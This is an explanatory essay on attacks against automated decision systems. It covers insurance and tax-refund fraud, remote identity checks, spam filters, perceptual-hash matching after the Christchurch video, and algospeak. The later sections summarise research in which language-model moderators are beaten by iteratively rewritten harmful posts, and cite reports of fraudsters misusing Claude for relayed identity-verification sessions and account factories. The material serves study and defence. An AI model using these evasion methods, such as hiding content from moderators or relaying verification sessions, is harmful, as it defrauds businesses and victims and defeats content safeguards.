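Herley's distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks settles much of the dispute. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost, as with spam and computer viruses. An attack is not scalable if it needs work on each target, such as researching a person's dog or talking someone into a transfer over several weeks. He thinks defenders can ignore some non-scalable attacks but need to take all scalable ones seriously.

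An exploit against an automatic system is close to a purely scalable attack. In the refund example, 1,000 refunds cost the cheat $220 and 2,000 cost $240, because almost all the money goes on the search. The cheat also doesn't need to look for rare victims, because the same victim pays every time. Turning access into money, which Herley considers the main obstacle for password thieves, is also much easier when the system itself hands out refunds or loans.

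The objection is much stronger where success gives the attacker nothing to sell, or where each use needs a new victim. It also holds where probing is risky, as at the guarded door. Herley adds that scalable attacks are easy to notice because they reach so many people, but this limits K only if somebody is looking. A person who read a thousand similar refund claims would notice the pattern, but a shop that has automated its refunds may have nobody reading them.

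### Whether AI tools have made trying cheaper

Herley acknowledged in 2016 that his argument depends on costs. If an attack cost nothing, the average gain would always exceed the cost, and defenders would have to assume that someone would try every possible attack. He thought costs were far from zero, because otherwise spam would drown out all other traffic. AI tools that write text and software may have lowered these costs since then.

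Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports from large-scale experiments that attackers can often compute adversarial examples in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. He thinks this gives them a computing advantage over defenders. The 2026 jailbreak tests described earlier didn't need a person to write each attempt. But researchers don't have to hide or open new accounts, so each try costs them less than it would cost a criminal.

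Evidence from actual crime is thin and points to little change so far. In *The Sutton effect*, the journalist Wendy Grossman reports from a workshop on the economics of security that Collier, Hughes and Thomas found little effect on cybercrime from "vibe coding" (having an AI tool write software from a description). Criminals had already automated much of the low-level work. Grossman expects them to adopt whatever works, and mentions chatbots sold for criminal use from $30 a month. Spread over the refund cheat's 10,000 tries, $30 is 0.3 cents per try.

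Others think the change has already happened. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, argues that once costs fall by a factor of 1,000, attackers can make more attempts instead of choosing targets carefully. In the refund example, a fall of that size would move the deterrent error rate from one in 2.5 million to one in 2.5 billion. The 1,000-fold fall is an opinion rather than a measurement, and prices quoted in the same post fit it poorly. One buyer of software exploits offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. If such attacks had become 1,000 times cheaper to find, competition between sellers should have pushed the price down, unless demand rose just as fast.

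AI tools would probably help the refund cheat less than the thief who needs dogs' names. Each attempt already costs the cheat only 2 cents, and a chatbot doesn't reduce the cost of new accounts and bank cards or the risk of prosecution. The thief's main cost is labour. If software could find a dog's name for 1 cent instead of $1, each person researched would bring in 9 cents of profit instead of a 90-cent loss. Attacks that Herley set aside in 2016 because they needed human effort for every victim could then become scalable, though the thief would still have to get the money out.

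### Whether people are easier to deceive

The shop could replace the checker with clerks, but people make mistakes too. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage and disguises, and cite research in which subtly altered images of the kind that fool models also fooled people who had little time to look. An intruder often does better by deceiving humans as well as the model. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a good prosthetic mask, which fools both the guard and the camera, would be a better choice than glasses that fool only the camera.

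The comparison depends on how often people err and how often a trick that fools one of them also fools the next. Suppose the clerks wrongly approve one false claim in 100, which is 100 times the checker's error rate, but each clerk makes different mistakes. The careless cheats' 20,000 claims would bring in $10,000 instead of $100. The searching cheat's 11,000 claims would bring in about $5,500 instead of $50,000, because a story that fooled one clerk would be no more likely than any other to fool the next. In total, the clerks would lose $15,500 and the checker $50,100.

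If nobody searches, the clerks are a poor choice because they lose $10,000 and the checker loses $100. Even without searching, anyone could profit by sending the clerks false claims in bulk, since each try costs 2 cents and earns 50 cents on average. To prevent this, the shop would have to rely on the clerks recognising a persistent claimant or on the claimant fearing prosecution.

Real clerks don't err independently, because they follow the same rules and have the same training. A claim that exploits a rule, such as a receipt waiver for small amounts, will therefore work on nearly all of them. A very good forged receipt may also fool nearly all of them, and probably the checker too. A deception that relies on a quirk of one model may not fool others. The Go program that beat KataGo, for example, lost to a novice.

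This gives automated systems a disadvantage that doesn't show up in their error rates. A shop that runs 100 copies of the checker in effect has one clerk, whom a cheat can study at leisure. To measure how much its human clerks differ, a shop could take a forged claim that fooled one of them and send it to all the others. If they accept it about as often as they accept other forgeries, their mistakes are independent and reusing a successful forgery doesn't help the attacker. If most of them accept it, the shop should calculate K for its clerks just as it would for the machine.

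## Fraud against automated payments and identity checks

The refund cheat is fictional, but American health insurers have faced real cheats for decades. Malcolm Sparrow, a former British police detective who teaches at Harvard, has studied how these cheats operate since the 1990s. The payment systems he describes follow rules written by programmers and use no machine learning, so his account shows how much of the problem comes from automating decisions, with or without AI.

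### Why a well-formed lie passes

Most American insurers pay doctors, clinics and equipment suppliers a fee for each service. The provider sends an electronic claim with the patient's identity, the diagnosis and the treatment. Sparrow (2008), in *Fraud in the U.S. Health-Care System*, explains that the insurer's computer checks that the price is within limits, the policy covers the treatment and the treatment suits the diagnosis. If the claim passes, the computer pays it, usually without anyone seeing it. Nobody checks that the patient was ill or that the treatment took place.

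Insurers designed automated claims systems for honest but overworked doctors who make mistakes on forms. When the system denies a claim, it therefore sends a notice explaining why, so that the doctor can get it right next time. A fraudster receives the same notices and can adjust a false claim until it passes. Once one claim has passed, 10,000 similar claims for other patients will pass too. Even a long run of denials doesn't make the system treat a provider as suspicious.

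Sparrow (1996) reports in *Automation Fosters Health Care Fraud* that investigators used the term "canned claims" for combinations of diagnosis, procedure and price that always get through. He adds that the fraudster benefits when the insurer's software works exactly as intended, because uniform processing makes a canned claim dependable. In *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Sparrow (2009) summarized the method as a rule for criminals, "learn to bill your lies correctly".

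A more accurate classifier would not close this gap. If a false claim contains exactly what a true one would, any system that reads only the claim has to treat the two alike. Suppose 1,000 providers submit claims that look the same and ten of them are lying. Paying them all is wrong 1% of the time and refusing them all is wrong 99% of the time, so the most accurate policy is to pay. Sparrow says that a pattern across many claims can sometimes raise suspicion, but that the only reliable test is to ask someone else, such as the patient or the referring doctor.

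Before payment, insurers' human reviewers see mainly the claims that the computer has flagged, so a claim that satisfies the computer's rules usually avoids the reviewers too. Six to 18 months after payment, other staff look for providers with unusual billing. They ask the provider for medical records, allow up to 90 days for a reply and assume that the records are genuine. A fraudster therefore needs a false record as well as a false claim, and most prepare the two together. In 1988, a New York court convicted the director of a medical centre that had billed for nearly 400,000 imaginary visits over seven years. The centre's computers produced both the claims and the matching charts.

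Sparrow wrote in 1996 that fraudsters usually learn to get around a new fixed control in less than a week. In 2008 he estimated that they need a few weeks, plus a few months for the new method to spread across the country, while the authorities could take years to respond. These are a practitioner's judgements, and he gives no data for them. If they are roughly right, an exploit against a health insurer lasts a long time even when the insurer keeps adding rules.

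### How rejections can help a fraudster

Sparrow's testimony describes an imaginary crook called Billy who buys lists of patients and doctors and bills Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some others. About one name in 100 on his lists belongs to someone who has died, gone to prison or left the country after a deportation order. If Medicare's computer rejects those claims and gives the reason, Billy can delete the names. He loses 1% of his takings, and his lists become much less likely to give him away.

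The example is a response to a series of reports by government inspectors, who found that Medicare paid $20.6 million in 1997 for services to patients who were already dead. A Senate committee found that it paid between $60 million and $92 million from 2000 to 2007 for services or equipment that dead doctors had supposedly ordered. The inspectors recommended rejecting such claims automatically. Sparrow thinks this treats evidence of a crime as a clerical error, and that Medicare should also stop paying the sender's other claims.

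Sparrow also uses the 1% figure to guess how much fraud lies behind the impossible claims. If one false claim in 100 names a dead person, the whole scheme is about 100 times as large as the part that inspectors can see. For the dead doctors, that gives between $6 billion and $9 billion over eight years. Sparrow concedes that there is no empirical evidence for the size of these schemes, and the estimate depends entirely on what share of the names on the stolen lists belong to dead people. If the share were 5%, the multiplier would be 20. Some of the claims may come from honest suppliers with a doctor's outdated number on file, although Sparrow rules this out. A claim for a dead patient is still strong evidence of fraud by the sender, and automatically rejecting the claim makes no use of that evidence.

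### Why audits miss the losses

Sparrow told the senators that fraud and abuse cost American health care hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that nobody knew even the first digit of the total. He thought it could be anywhere from $100 billion to $500 billion, or about 4% to 21% of the $2.4 trillion that forecasters expected the country to spend on health in 2008. In 1996 he had dismissed an official estimate of 10% because nobody had measured the problem, and his own range wasn't based on measurement either.

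From 1996 to 2002, government auditors drew random samples of paid Medicare claims and estimated the share of the money that Medicare should not have paid. The estimate fell from 14%, or $23.2 billion, in 1996 to 6.3%, or $13.3 billion, in 2002. The Clinton administration, which left office in 2001, claimed to have cut the problem in half.

The sampling was sound, but the auditors judged each claim by the records the provider sent, without meeting any providers or contacting most of the patients. A false claim with a matching false record therefore counted as a correct payment. In machine-learning terms, the test set was representative, but fraudsters could label their own entries.

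A made-up example shows how this can lower the measured error rate. Suppose four in every 100 claims contain honest mistakes and ten are lies. In the first audit, half of the liars have no records to send, so the auditors find four mistakes and five lies, or 9%. By a later audit, nine in ten liars have learned to send false records, so the auditors find four mistakes and one lie, or 5%. The measured rate has almost halved, but 14 in every 100 claims are still wrong.

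Sparrow suggests this as one explanation for the official decline. Another is that automation reduced ordinary processing errors, which made up most of what the audits could detect. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the audit method in 2000 and found that it would miss claims for services nobody had provided. It concluded that losses were therefore higher than the estimate, by an unknown amount.

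Better measurement would cost little compared with the sums at stake, but Sparrow found few organisations willing to try it. Private insurers almost never run valid studies of their losses. The industry spent about 0.1% of payments on controls, and government inspectors reported recovering about $17 for every dollar they spent. Sparrow takes that return as a sign of neglect, though officials could present it as efficiency, because a well-funded programme would keep spending until the last dollar recovered only about a dollar. Medicare's accounts discourage this because claims are paid from a trust fund and checks from general taxes, so an official who spends more on checks sees none of the savings in the same budget.

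### Tax refunds after electronic filing

The U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened electronic filing to the whole country in 1990, and its fast refunds attracted both honest taxpayers and criminals. According to GAO figures that Stathis (1994) gave Congress in *Electronic Filing Fraud*, the IRS identified 12,488 fraudulent electronic returns in the first ten months of 1992 and 25,633 in the same months of 1993. Electronic filing grew by only 13%, to about 12 million returns, so the share identified as fraudulent rose from about one in 850 to one in 470. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1993), which also counts paper returns, gives about 54,000 fraudulent refund claims for 1993, roughly twice as many as in 1992.

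The 25,633 electronic returns claimed about $53 million. The IRS reported stopping $29 million of this, but its auditors estimated that it had paid out $3 million of that amount anyway, bringing the total paid to about $27 million.

These figures cover only the fraud that the IRS noticed. GAO (1994) could not tell how much of the increase came from more fraud and how much from better detection. In 1995 IRS staff identified fewer fraudulent returns, which GAO's *IRS Efforts to Control Fraud in 1995* attributes mostly to new filters at the point of filing and to trouble with new procedures. A false return that a filter turns away never reaches the staff's count. The count can therefore fall when controls improve, when they break down, or when fraudsters stop trying. New schemes enter the figures only after investigators learn to recognise them, so detected fraud tends to lag behind the real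 amount.

A random sample in 1994 found far more fraud. According to Sparrow's 1996 article, the IRS sent criminal investigators to check randomly chosen refund requests, mostly for a tax credit for low-paid workers. They found that 38.8% of the claims for this credit were inflated or entirely unmerited, and classed 19% as outright fraud even on the most conservative definition. About 26% of the money was going to the wrong people. The IRS had chosen this kind of refund because it suspected a problem there, so the figures don't apply to all tax returns. But about one claim in five is so much higher than one return in 470 that the routine count must have missed a great deal of fraud.

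Stricter screening also flagged many returns by mistake. In 1993, the IRS reviewed about three million returns that its computers had marked as potentially fraudulent and found fraud in fewer than 1%. It also singled out 157,000 electronic returns from apparent first-time filers, because many fraudulent returns had come from people with no filing history. Its auditors found that 44% of these were singled out by mistake because the program had missed earlier joint returns filed with a spouse. Those taxpayers waited longer for their refunds.

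Sparrow later extended the argument to any programme that pays claims electronically, on trust and by predictable rules. In the Los Angeles Times (2011), he called such systems "utterly transparent electronic cash machines". He accepted that they are the right way to serve honest claimants, who are most of their users.

### Billions billed and millions paid

Fraudsters have continued to favour medical equipment for false claims. In 2008, a couple in Florida admitted to $420 million of them. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced Operation Gold Rush, the largest case it has ever charged by amount claimed. That case also involved medical equipment, which Fortune (2025) identifies as urinary catheters.

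The IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025) describes allegations that no court had yet tested. A criminal group based in Russia and elsewhere bought dozens of American equipment companies that already had permission to bill Medicare, and paid foreigners and others to pose as the companies' owners. It then used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to send Medicare over $10.6 billion in false claims, or about $10,000 per person. When the authorities shut down one company, the group bought another.

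Medicare paid about $41 million, or 0.4% of the amount billed. Private insurers that sell supplementary cover to Medicare patients paid nearly $900 million, more than 20 times as much. Prosecutors did not explain the difference in their announcement. The private insurers may have relied on Medicare's acceptance of a claim without checking it themselves, in which case one wrong decision would have caused two payments.

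The case was part of a larger set of prosecutions that the government announced the same day. The IRS (2025) reports 324 defendants and over $14.6 billion in intended loss, the amount the defendants allegedly tried to get. Fox News' *DOJ unveils multibillion-dollar healthcare fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's Matthew Galeotti put the actual loss at $2.9 billion. Axios' *DOJ boasts record-breaking $14.6B health fraud "takedown"* (2025) also gives the value of the seized assets.

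| | Intended loss | Actual loss | Seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gold Rush | $10.6 billion | about $940 million | $27.7 million |
| All cases in the announcement | $14.6 billion | $2.9 billion | over $245 million |

If the totals count Gold Rush the same way the indictment does, the other cases had an intended loss of about $4 billion and an actual loss of about $2 billion. Those schemes collected about half of what they claimed, while Gold Rush collected less than a tenth. Intended loss measures how much a fraudster tried to get, and a fraudster can raise it just by billing more. Some of it may also have been impossible to collect, because Medicare pays set prices no matter how much a supplier bills.

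Gold Rush also shows that mass billing can be noticed, unlike the 10,000 identical claims that a computer pays in Sparrow's example. The government says that its investigators and Medicare officials kept the group from receiving most of the money. Billing on that scale is easy to spot for anyone who looks at the totals, as Herley said of scalable attacks. A more patient group could have kept each company's claims within the ordinary range, and we can't tell from the announcement of a large case how many small ones go undetected.

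### What a false acceptance rate means for identity checks

Gold Rush relied on stolen identities, which many companies now try to detect when someone opens an account. Banks and other businesses that are legally required to verify their customers' identities often do so remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software looks for signs of forgery, compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the document and tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera.

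The false acceptance rate of such a check is the share of impostors it lets through:

false acceptance rate = impostors accepted ÷ impostors who tried

An identity check's false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent applications it accepts, so honest applications don't affect it. Suppose a company with a false acceptance rate of 0.5% receives a million honest applications and 20,000 fraudulent ones. It opens 100 fraudulent accounts, or about one in every 10,000 new accounts, and the system looks nearly perfect to a manager who considers all accounts together. A gang then submits another 100,000 fraudulent applications. The rate is unchanged, and the company opens 500 more fraudulent accounts. If each application costs the gang 50 cents and each account yields $1,000 in loans or sign-up bonuses, the gang spends $50,000 and takes $500,000.

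In this example the gang makes a profit without reusing anything or learning from its failures. By the break-even rule, the company would have to get its false acceptance rate below 0.05%, a tenth of its current rate, to make the attempts unprofitable. That improvement would make little difference to an impostor who makes one attempt for one account, but a great deal to a gang that automates the work.

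The FIDO Alliance's limits for fingerprint and face readers are of little help with remote checks, because they apply to devices that a laboratory can examine. The company running a remote check doesn't control the camera, so an attacker may be able to feed a recorded or generated video straight into the software. A test in which people hold masks and photographs up to a lens doesn't measure that risk.

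### Reused faces, documents and sessions

An attacker who reuses a face can pass the face comparison without the matching software making an error. If one person puts their own photograph on 50 forged documents with different names, their selfie will correctly match every document. The attack then depends on an error in the forgery check. If that check misses one document because of how it was made, it will probably miss others made the same way.

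To catch the reused face, the company has to compare each new applicant with its earlier customers. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, an honest applicant compared with a million existing customers will match about 100 strangers. To make a false match unlikely, the rate has to be around 1 in 100 million. A threshold that strict makes it easier for a repeat applicant to pass as someone new by changing their appearance or the lighting. A gang can also use each stolen identity once at each of 20 companies, and none of them will see a repeat unless they share records.

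Fraudsters can go further and use a check that a real person has passed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that misused its Claude models and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by a Russian-speaking fraudster whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) summarises the case. The fraudster sent victims to an imitation of a company's verification page, which passed their answers on to the real one. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the fraudster captured their documents and their verified session, the record a website uses to recognise someone who has already proved who they are. The fraudster then continued the session on another machine.

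The face, the document and the person in front of the camera were all real, so the check gave the right answer, and cutting the false acceptance rate to zero would not have helped. Fingerprint recommends looking for a verified identity that suddenly appears on an unfamiliar device. This advice is reasonable, but Fingerprint sells device identification software.

The same fraudster also ran what Fingerprint's summary calls a fraud account factory. Automated programs signed up for accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, each disguised as a different user on a different device and home connection. They used a paid outside service to solve CAPTCHAs, read the confirmation emails and went through the identity checks without a person's help. This lowers the cost of new accounts, which was the largest part of the cost of each attempt for the refund cheat.

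In another case, GTG-15001, a studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run invented personas that chatted with users. The studio ran thousands of these personas, according to *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (Shivam, 2026). It still paid gig workers to appear in live video calls, which made victims less suspicious, so it had automated only part of a fraud that used to need hours of human work on each victim. It also gave the parts of each app different internal names, because app stores look for similarities in code to link apps from the same source. This is the same technique as varying a failing input to avoid a filter for exact copies.

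These cases don't show how common such fraud is. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they are not typical. It can also observe only what people do with its own models.

### Wrong answers and stolen credentials

A company may lose money to a false customer because its software accepted a fake, because the software correctly accepted a real person's stolen documents or session, or because the thief signed in with a stolen password without going through the check. A better model would help only in the first case.

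Thieves may have no reason to search for a model's errors when they can use stolen credentials, which Anthropic's other cases show are plentiful. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The same person also ran an online shop that sold stolen payment cards with the cardholders' personal details. Another group copied over 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, which serve the same purpose as a verified session, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

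None of the loss figures in this section separates these causes. The $2.9 billion in the 2025 health cases includes claims made in the names of real patients by companies authorized to bill, and in many of them the computer probably applied its rules correctly to false information. These cases don't show how often identity fraud losses come from a model's error rather than stolen credentials. The victims may not know either, since a lender can easily record a loan as an ordinary unpaid debt when someone borrows in an invented name and disappears.

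A company could estimate the share by picking accepted accounts at random and independently confirming each customer's identity, as the IRS did with its refund claims. This works well where fraud is common. If 10% of claims are false, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of them. If one account in 10,000 is false, about nine in ten samples of that size will contain none, and finding 100 cases to sort by cause would take about a million checks.

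## Spam filters and content moderation

Unlike a false insurance claim that only has to satisfy a computer, spam also has to persuade the person who opens it, and a pirated boxing match has to be worth watching. This limits how much people can change banned material to get it past a filter. But they usually find out quickly whether an attempt has worked. A spammer can open an account with the email service and see which test messages arrive, and a user whose post disappears can try another wording. If the platform closes the account, they can often open a new one easily.

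### Spam filtering as a contest

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. Such a filter learns from labelled mail how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

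Spammers could lower a message's total spam score with misspellings such as "vi@gra" or with the image-only messages that Gilmer and colleagues mention. They also added harmless words unrelated to the product.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which both sides weigh gains against losses. One test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost one point for each added word, so it could add up to 20 words without a net loss. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer added the most effective words, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, which keeps the advertisement's meaning, the filter missed 408.

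The researchers then built a filter that accounts for this behaviour. When a message looks legitimate, the filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly that text and factors in their probability. It missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, and it blocked no more legitimate mail than the ordinary filter.

This success relied on assumptions that favored the filter. It was given the spammer's costs and options, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns for several rounds, with the spammer adding words each time. The anticipating filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but the two sides never reached a stable state. When spammers used certain words heavily, the filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then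 dropped them, and after a while the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again.

### How many test messages a spammer needs

Dalvi's spammer knew every weight in the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how well a spammer could do without that knowledge. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which sets all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. They then counted how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

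| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Short search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Long search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Tests on ordinary mail favored the maximum entropy filter over naive Bayes, although it was easier to attack. At the same rate of wrongly blocked messages, it missed 31% less spam. But it relied more heavily on a small number of words, and a spammer who could send test messages needed only about a third as many added words to beat it.

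Adding random dictionary words made a message look slightly more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it. Comparing public collections of spam with news articles and old online discussions gave the spammer better guesses about which words to add, and required no contact with the filter.

A search is more worthwhile when the filter protects more mailboxes. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but think 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. For 10 million emails, the short search against the maximum entropy filter takes one test message for every 2,300 emails sent.

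Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks had cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining on mail that included attacked spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack, whether or not the spammer added words. However, the test spam used the same word lists as the retraining spam, so the result shows only that old lists stop working. The spammer could search for a new list with a few thousand more messages. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than that.

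### Matching files against a banned list

Once a platform has identified a banned picture or video, it can store a fingerprint of the file, a string of bits called a hash, and compare every upload with its list of hashes instead of judging the content again. Cryptographic hashes don't work for edited copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different value. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay nearly the same when a picture still looks the same to a person. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), two images usually count as a match if the share of bits that differ between their hashes is below a threshold.

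Perceptual hashes cope with some edits much better than others. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tests PDQ, a hash developed at Facebook, at four thresholds. Compressing an image never broke the match. Applying a filter broke 88% of matches at the strictest threshold and 27% at the loosest. Rotating the image broke every match at all four thresholds. The researchers think training a hash on edited copies could fix such weaknesses.

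A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures. Suppose two unrelated images match by chance once in a trillion comparisons. A platform that checks 100 million uploads a day against a million banned files makes 100 trillion comparisons, so it flags about 100 innocent uploads a day. If loosening the threshold makes chance matches 1,000 times as common, the platform flags about 100,000 a day.

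### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), written by a Facebook vice president, reports that fewer than 200 people watched live and that nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook's automatic detection did not flag the video, which Rosen attributed to a shortage of similar footage to train it on. He added that if a detector mistakenly flagged thousands of video game streams, reviewers could miss a real attack.

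The New Zealand shooting video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy hosted elsewhere. Facebook hashed the original so that its systems could block visually similar uploads. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people posted them. The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019) reports that YouTube received one attempted upload of the video every second at the peak.

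Facebook stopped about 80% of the copies it knew of before anyone could see them. The true share is lower if it missed some copies. The figures don't include how many people watched the 300,000 copies that got through, and some of those may have been uploaded before the hash was in place.

Rosen blamed the misses on the number of different versions, of which Facebook found more than 800 that were visually distinct. A core group kept uploading new edits designed to evade the matching, but many other people altered the video unintentionally by filming a television or recording their screen. If the 300,000 posted copies had been spread evenly over 800 versions, each version would have been posted about 375 times before Facebook blocked it. This is a rough estimate of the exploit lifetime, K, and the real numbers were surely very uneven.

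Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture was altered. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook shared the 800 versions with other companies through a common database, so that a copy caught on Facebook could be blocked elsewhere. The work continued well beyond the first day, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* gives a later Facebook total of 4.5 million removed items related to the attack.

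### New fakes and the detector's approval

Matching can't catch newly made fakes, so a platform that wants to stop them needs a classifier, such as the 99% accurate detector in Goodfellow's example. Propagandists can keep trying until one fake passes and then spread it widely, and the detector's approval makes people more likely to believe it.

Suppose people upload 100 real images, and 100 propagandists upload one fake each. A fake-image detector approves 99 of the real images and one fake, so 99% of the approved images are real. If each propagandist can instead try up to 100 different fakes, stopping at the first success, about 63 of them will succeed, and 39% of the approved images will be fake. The detector is as accurate as before, but viewers can no longer treat its approval as 99% reliable.

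Goodfellow doesn't expect better detectors to solve the problem of fake images in the long run. In theory, with enough data and computing power, people who make fakes can match real images so closely that a detector does no better than guessing. He suggests that cryptographic signatures on genuine pictures may be more useful, because they don't depend on spotting flaws in the fakes.

### Coded wording as a shared search

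People also disguise what they write so that readers understand it but moderation software doesn't catch it. Researchers call this algospeak. It includes altered spellings, emoji and ordinary words that a group has given a second meaning. A spammer has to search for good words alone, but a whole community can search for algospeak, with people trying different wordings and copying the ones that stay up. Lowd and Meek's short searches took 3,000 to 4,300 test messages. A thousand people who each post four times make about as many tests, without any of them behaving unusually.

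Coded wording that gets past a filter can also confuse readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and confirmed that GPT-4o recognised them all. They then used seven methods to disguise one to five of the most telling words in each sentence, and gave the results to seven language models.

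Hiding half of the misinformation from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, took an average of 2.7 code words per sentence, or 4.4 paraphrased words. Replacing four words with code words hid 80% of the sentences, but when the researchers misspelled five words instead, the model still caught more than 80%. Misspelling words, as spammers did with "vi@gra", seems to work much less well on a model that can read through typing errors.

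The same model could recover the original wording only 40% of the time once a sentence contained a single code word. It still recognised most such sentences as misinformation, presumably because the other words revealed the subject. A reader who does not know the code might therefore lose the meaning before the model stops detecting the misinformation. Fillies and colleagues expect communities with shared references to understand more heavily disguised sentences, since their members already know what the code words mean. However, they tested no human readers, and 20 sentences on one subject are too few to show whether the results apply to other topics.

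A moderator that knows how people construct codes may recognise new ones, which a list of banned words can't do. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, added a classification of the ways people construct codes to the instructions of several language models and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Compared with the best existing classification, theirs gave small but useful gains in accuracy of 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

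### Language models as moderators

Platforms have begun to replace older classifiers with language models, which understand context better. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models moderate posts that people keep rewriting to evade them. The researchers collected 5,002 posts that had got past moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms before users reported them. The posts included gambling, pornography, abuse, spam and advertising that lures users elsewhere.

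The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meaning and disguise. For each group, a language model wrote one rewriting strategy, applied it to the posts and tested the rewrites on the moderator. It then revised the strategy and kept the revision only if the new version worked better. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and its harmful meaning was still recognisable in a separate check.

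After 12 rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewrites succeeded against seven leading models. The rate ranged from about 73% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. In 139 of the 229 groups, the average success rate was above 80%, so a single strategy usually worked across a whole group of posts. If every round tested every post, the attack on each group used about 260 verdicts from the moderator, far fewer than the spammers' searches used.

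Abusive posts were the hardest to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography. An insult may lose its force when the reader has to decode it, but someone looking for pornography has a reason to make the effort.

These success rates don't apply to harmful posts in general, because every post in the collection had already evaded one moderation system. A rewrite counted as a success only if a model judged that people would understand it. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed that 83.8% of the rewrites the model had accepted were readable. Jian and colleagues believe the model more often made the opposite error, rejecting readable rewrites, so they treat their results as a lower bound.

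They also tested three small models before and after extra training on real moderation data. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two. Lowd and Meek's retrained filters had recovered almost completely, but those filters faced word lists like the ones used to retrain them, while the small models faced an attacker who searched again after the training.

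Older classifiers also have trouble with altered text. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on human writing often misjudge toxic text written by language models, and cites work in which altered text cut such classifiers' accuracy to nearly zero. Its own experiments suggest that the weakness can be concentrated in a small part of a model. One attention head, a component that relates words in a text to each other, accounted for up to 70.4 percentage points of the accuracy the researchers recovered on attacked text.

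### What stricter filters cost other people

A platform can respond to evasion by blocking anything that looks slightly suspicious. Suppose it receives 100 million posts a day, of which one in 1,000 breaks its rules. Its filter catches 80% of those and wrongly removes 0.1% of the permitted posts. With a stricter threshold, the filter catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts but wrongly removes 0.5% of the permitted ones. The platform then catches 10,000 more rule-breaking posts a day and removes about 400,000 more permitted ones.

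The gain may also be temporary, because people who write harmful posts can reword them until the catch rate falls back to 80%. Ordinary users aren't trying to beat the filter and often won't know which word triggered it, so the 400,000 extra removals continue.

Spam filters adjusted to block fewer legitimate messages can miss much more spam. When Dalvi and colleagues increased the penalty for wrongly blocking a legitimate message 100-fold, the number of legitimate messages the ordinary filter blocked fell from two to one, but the number of spam messages it missed rose from 94 to 165. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, although some of those blocked messages counted as legitimate only because users had mislabelled them. When they tried 5%, the filters were easier to beat.

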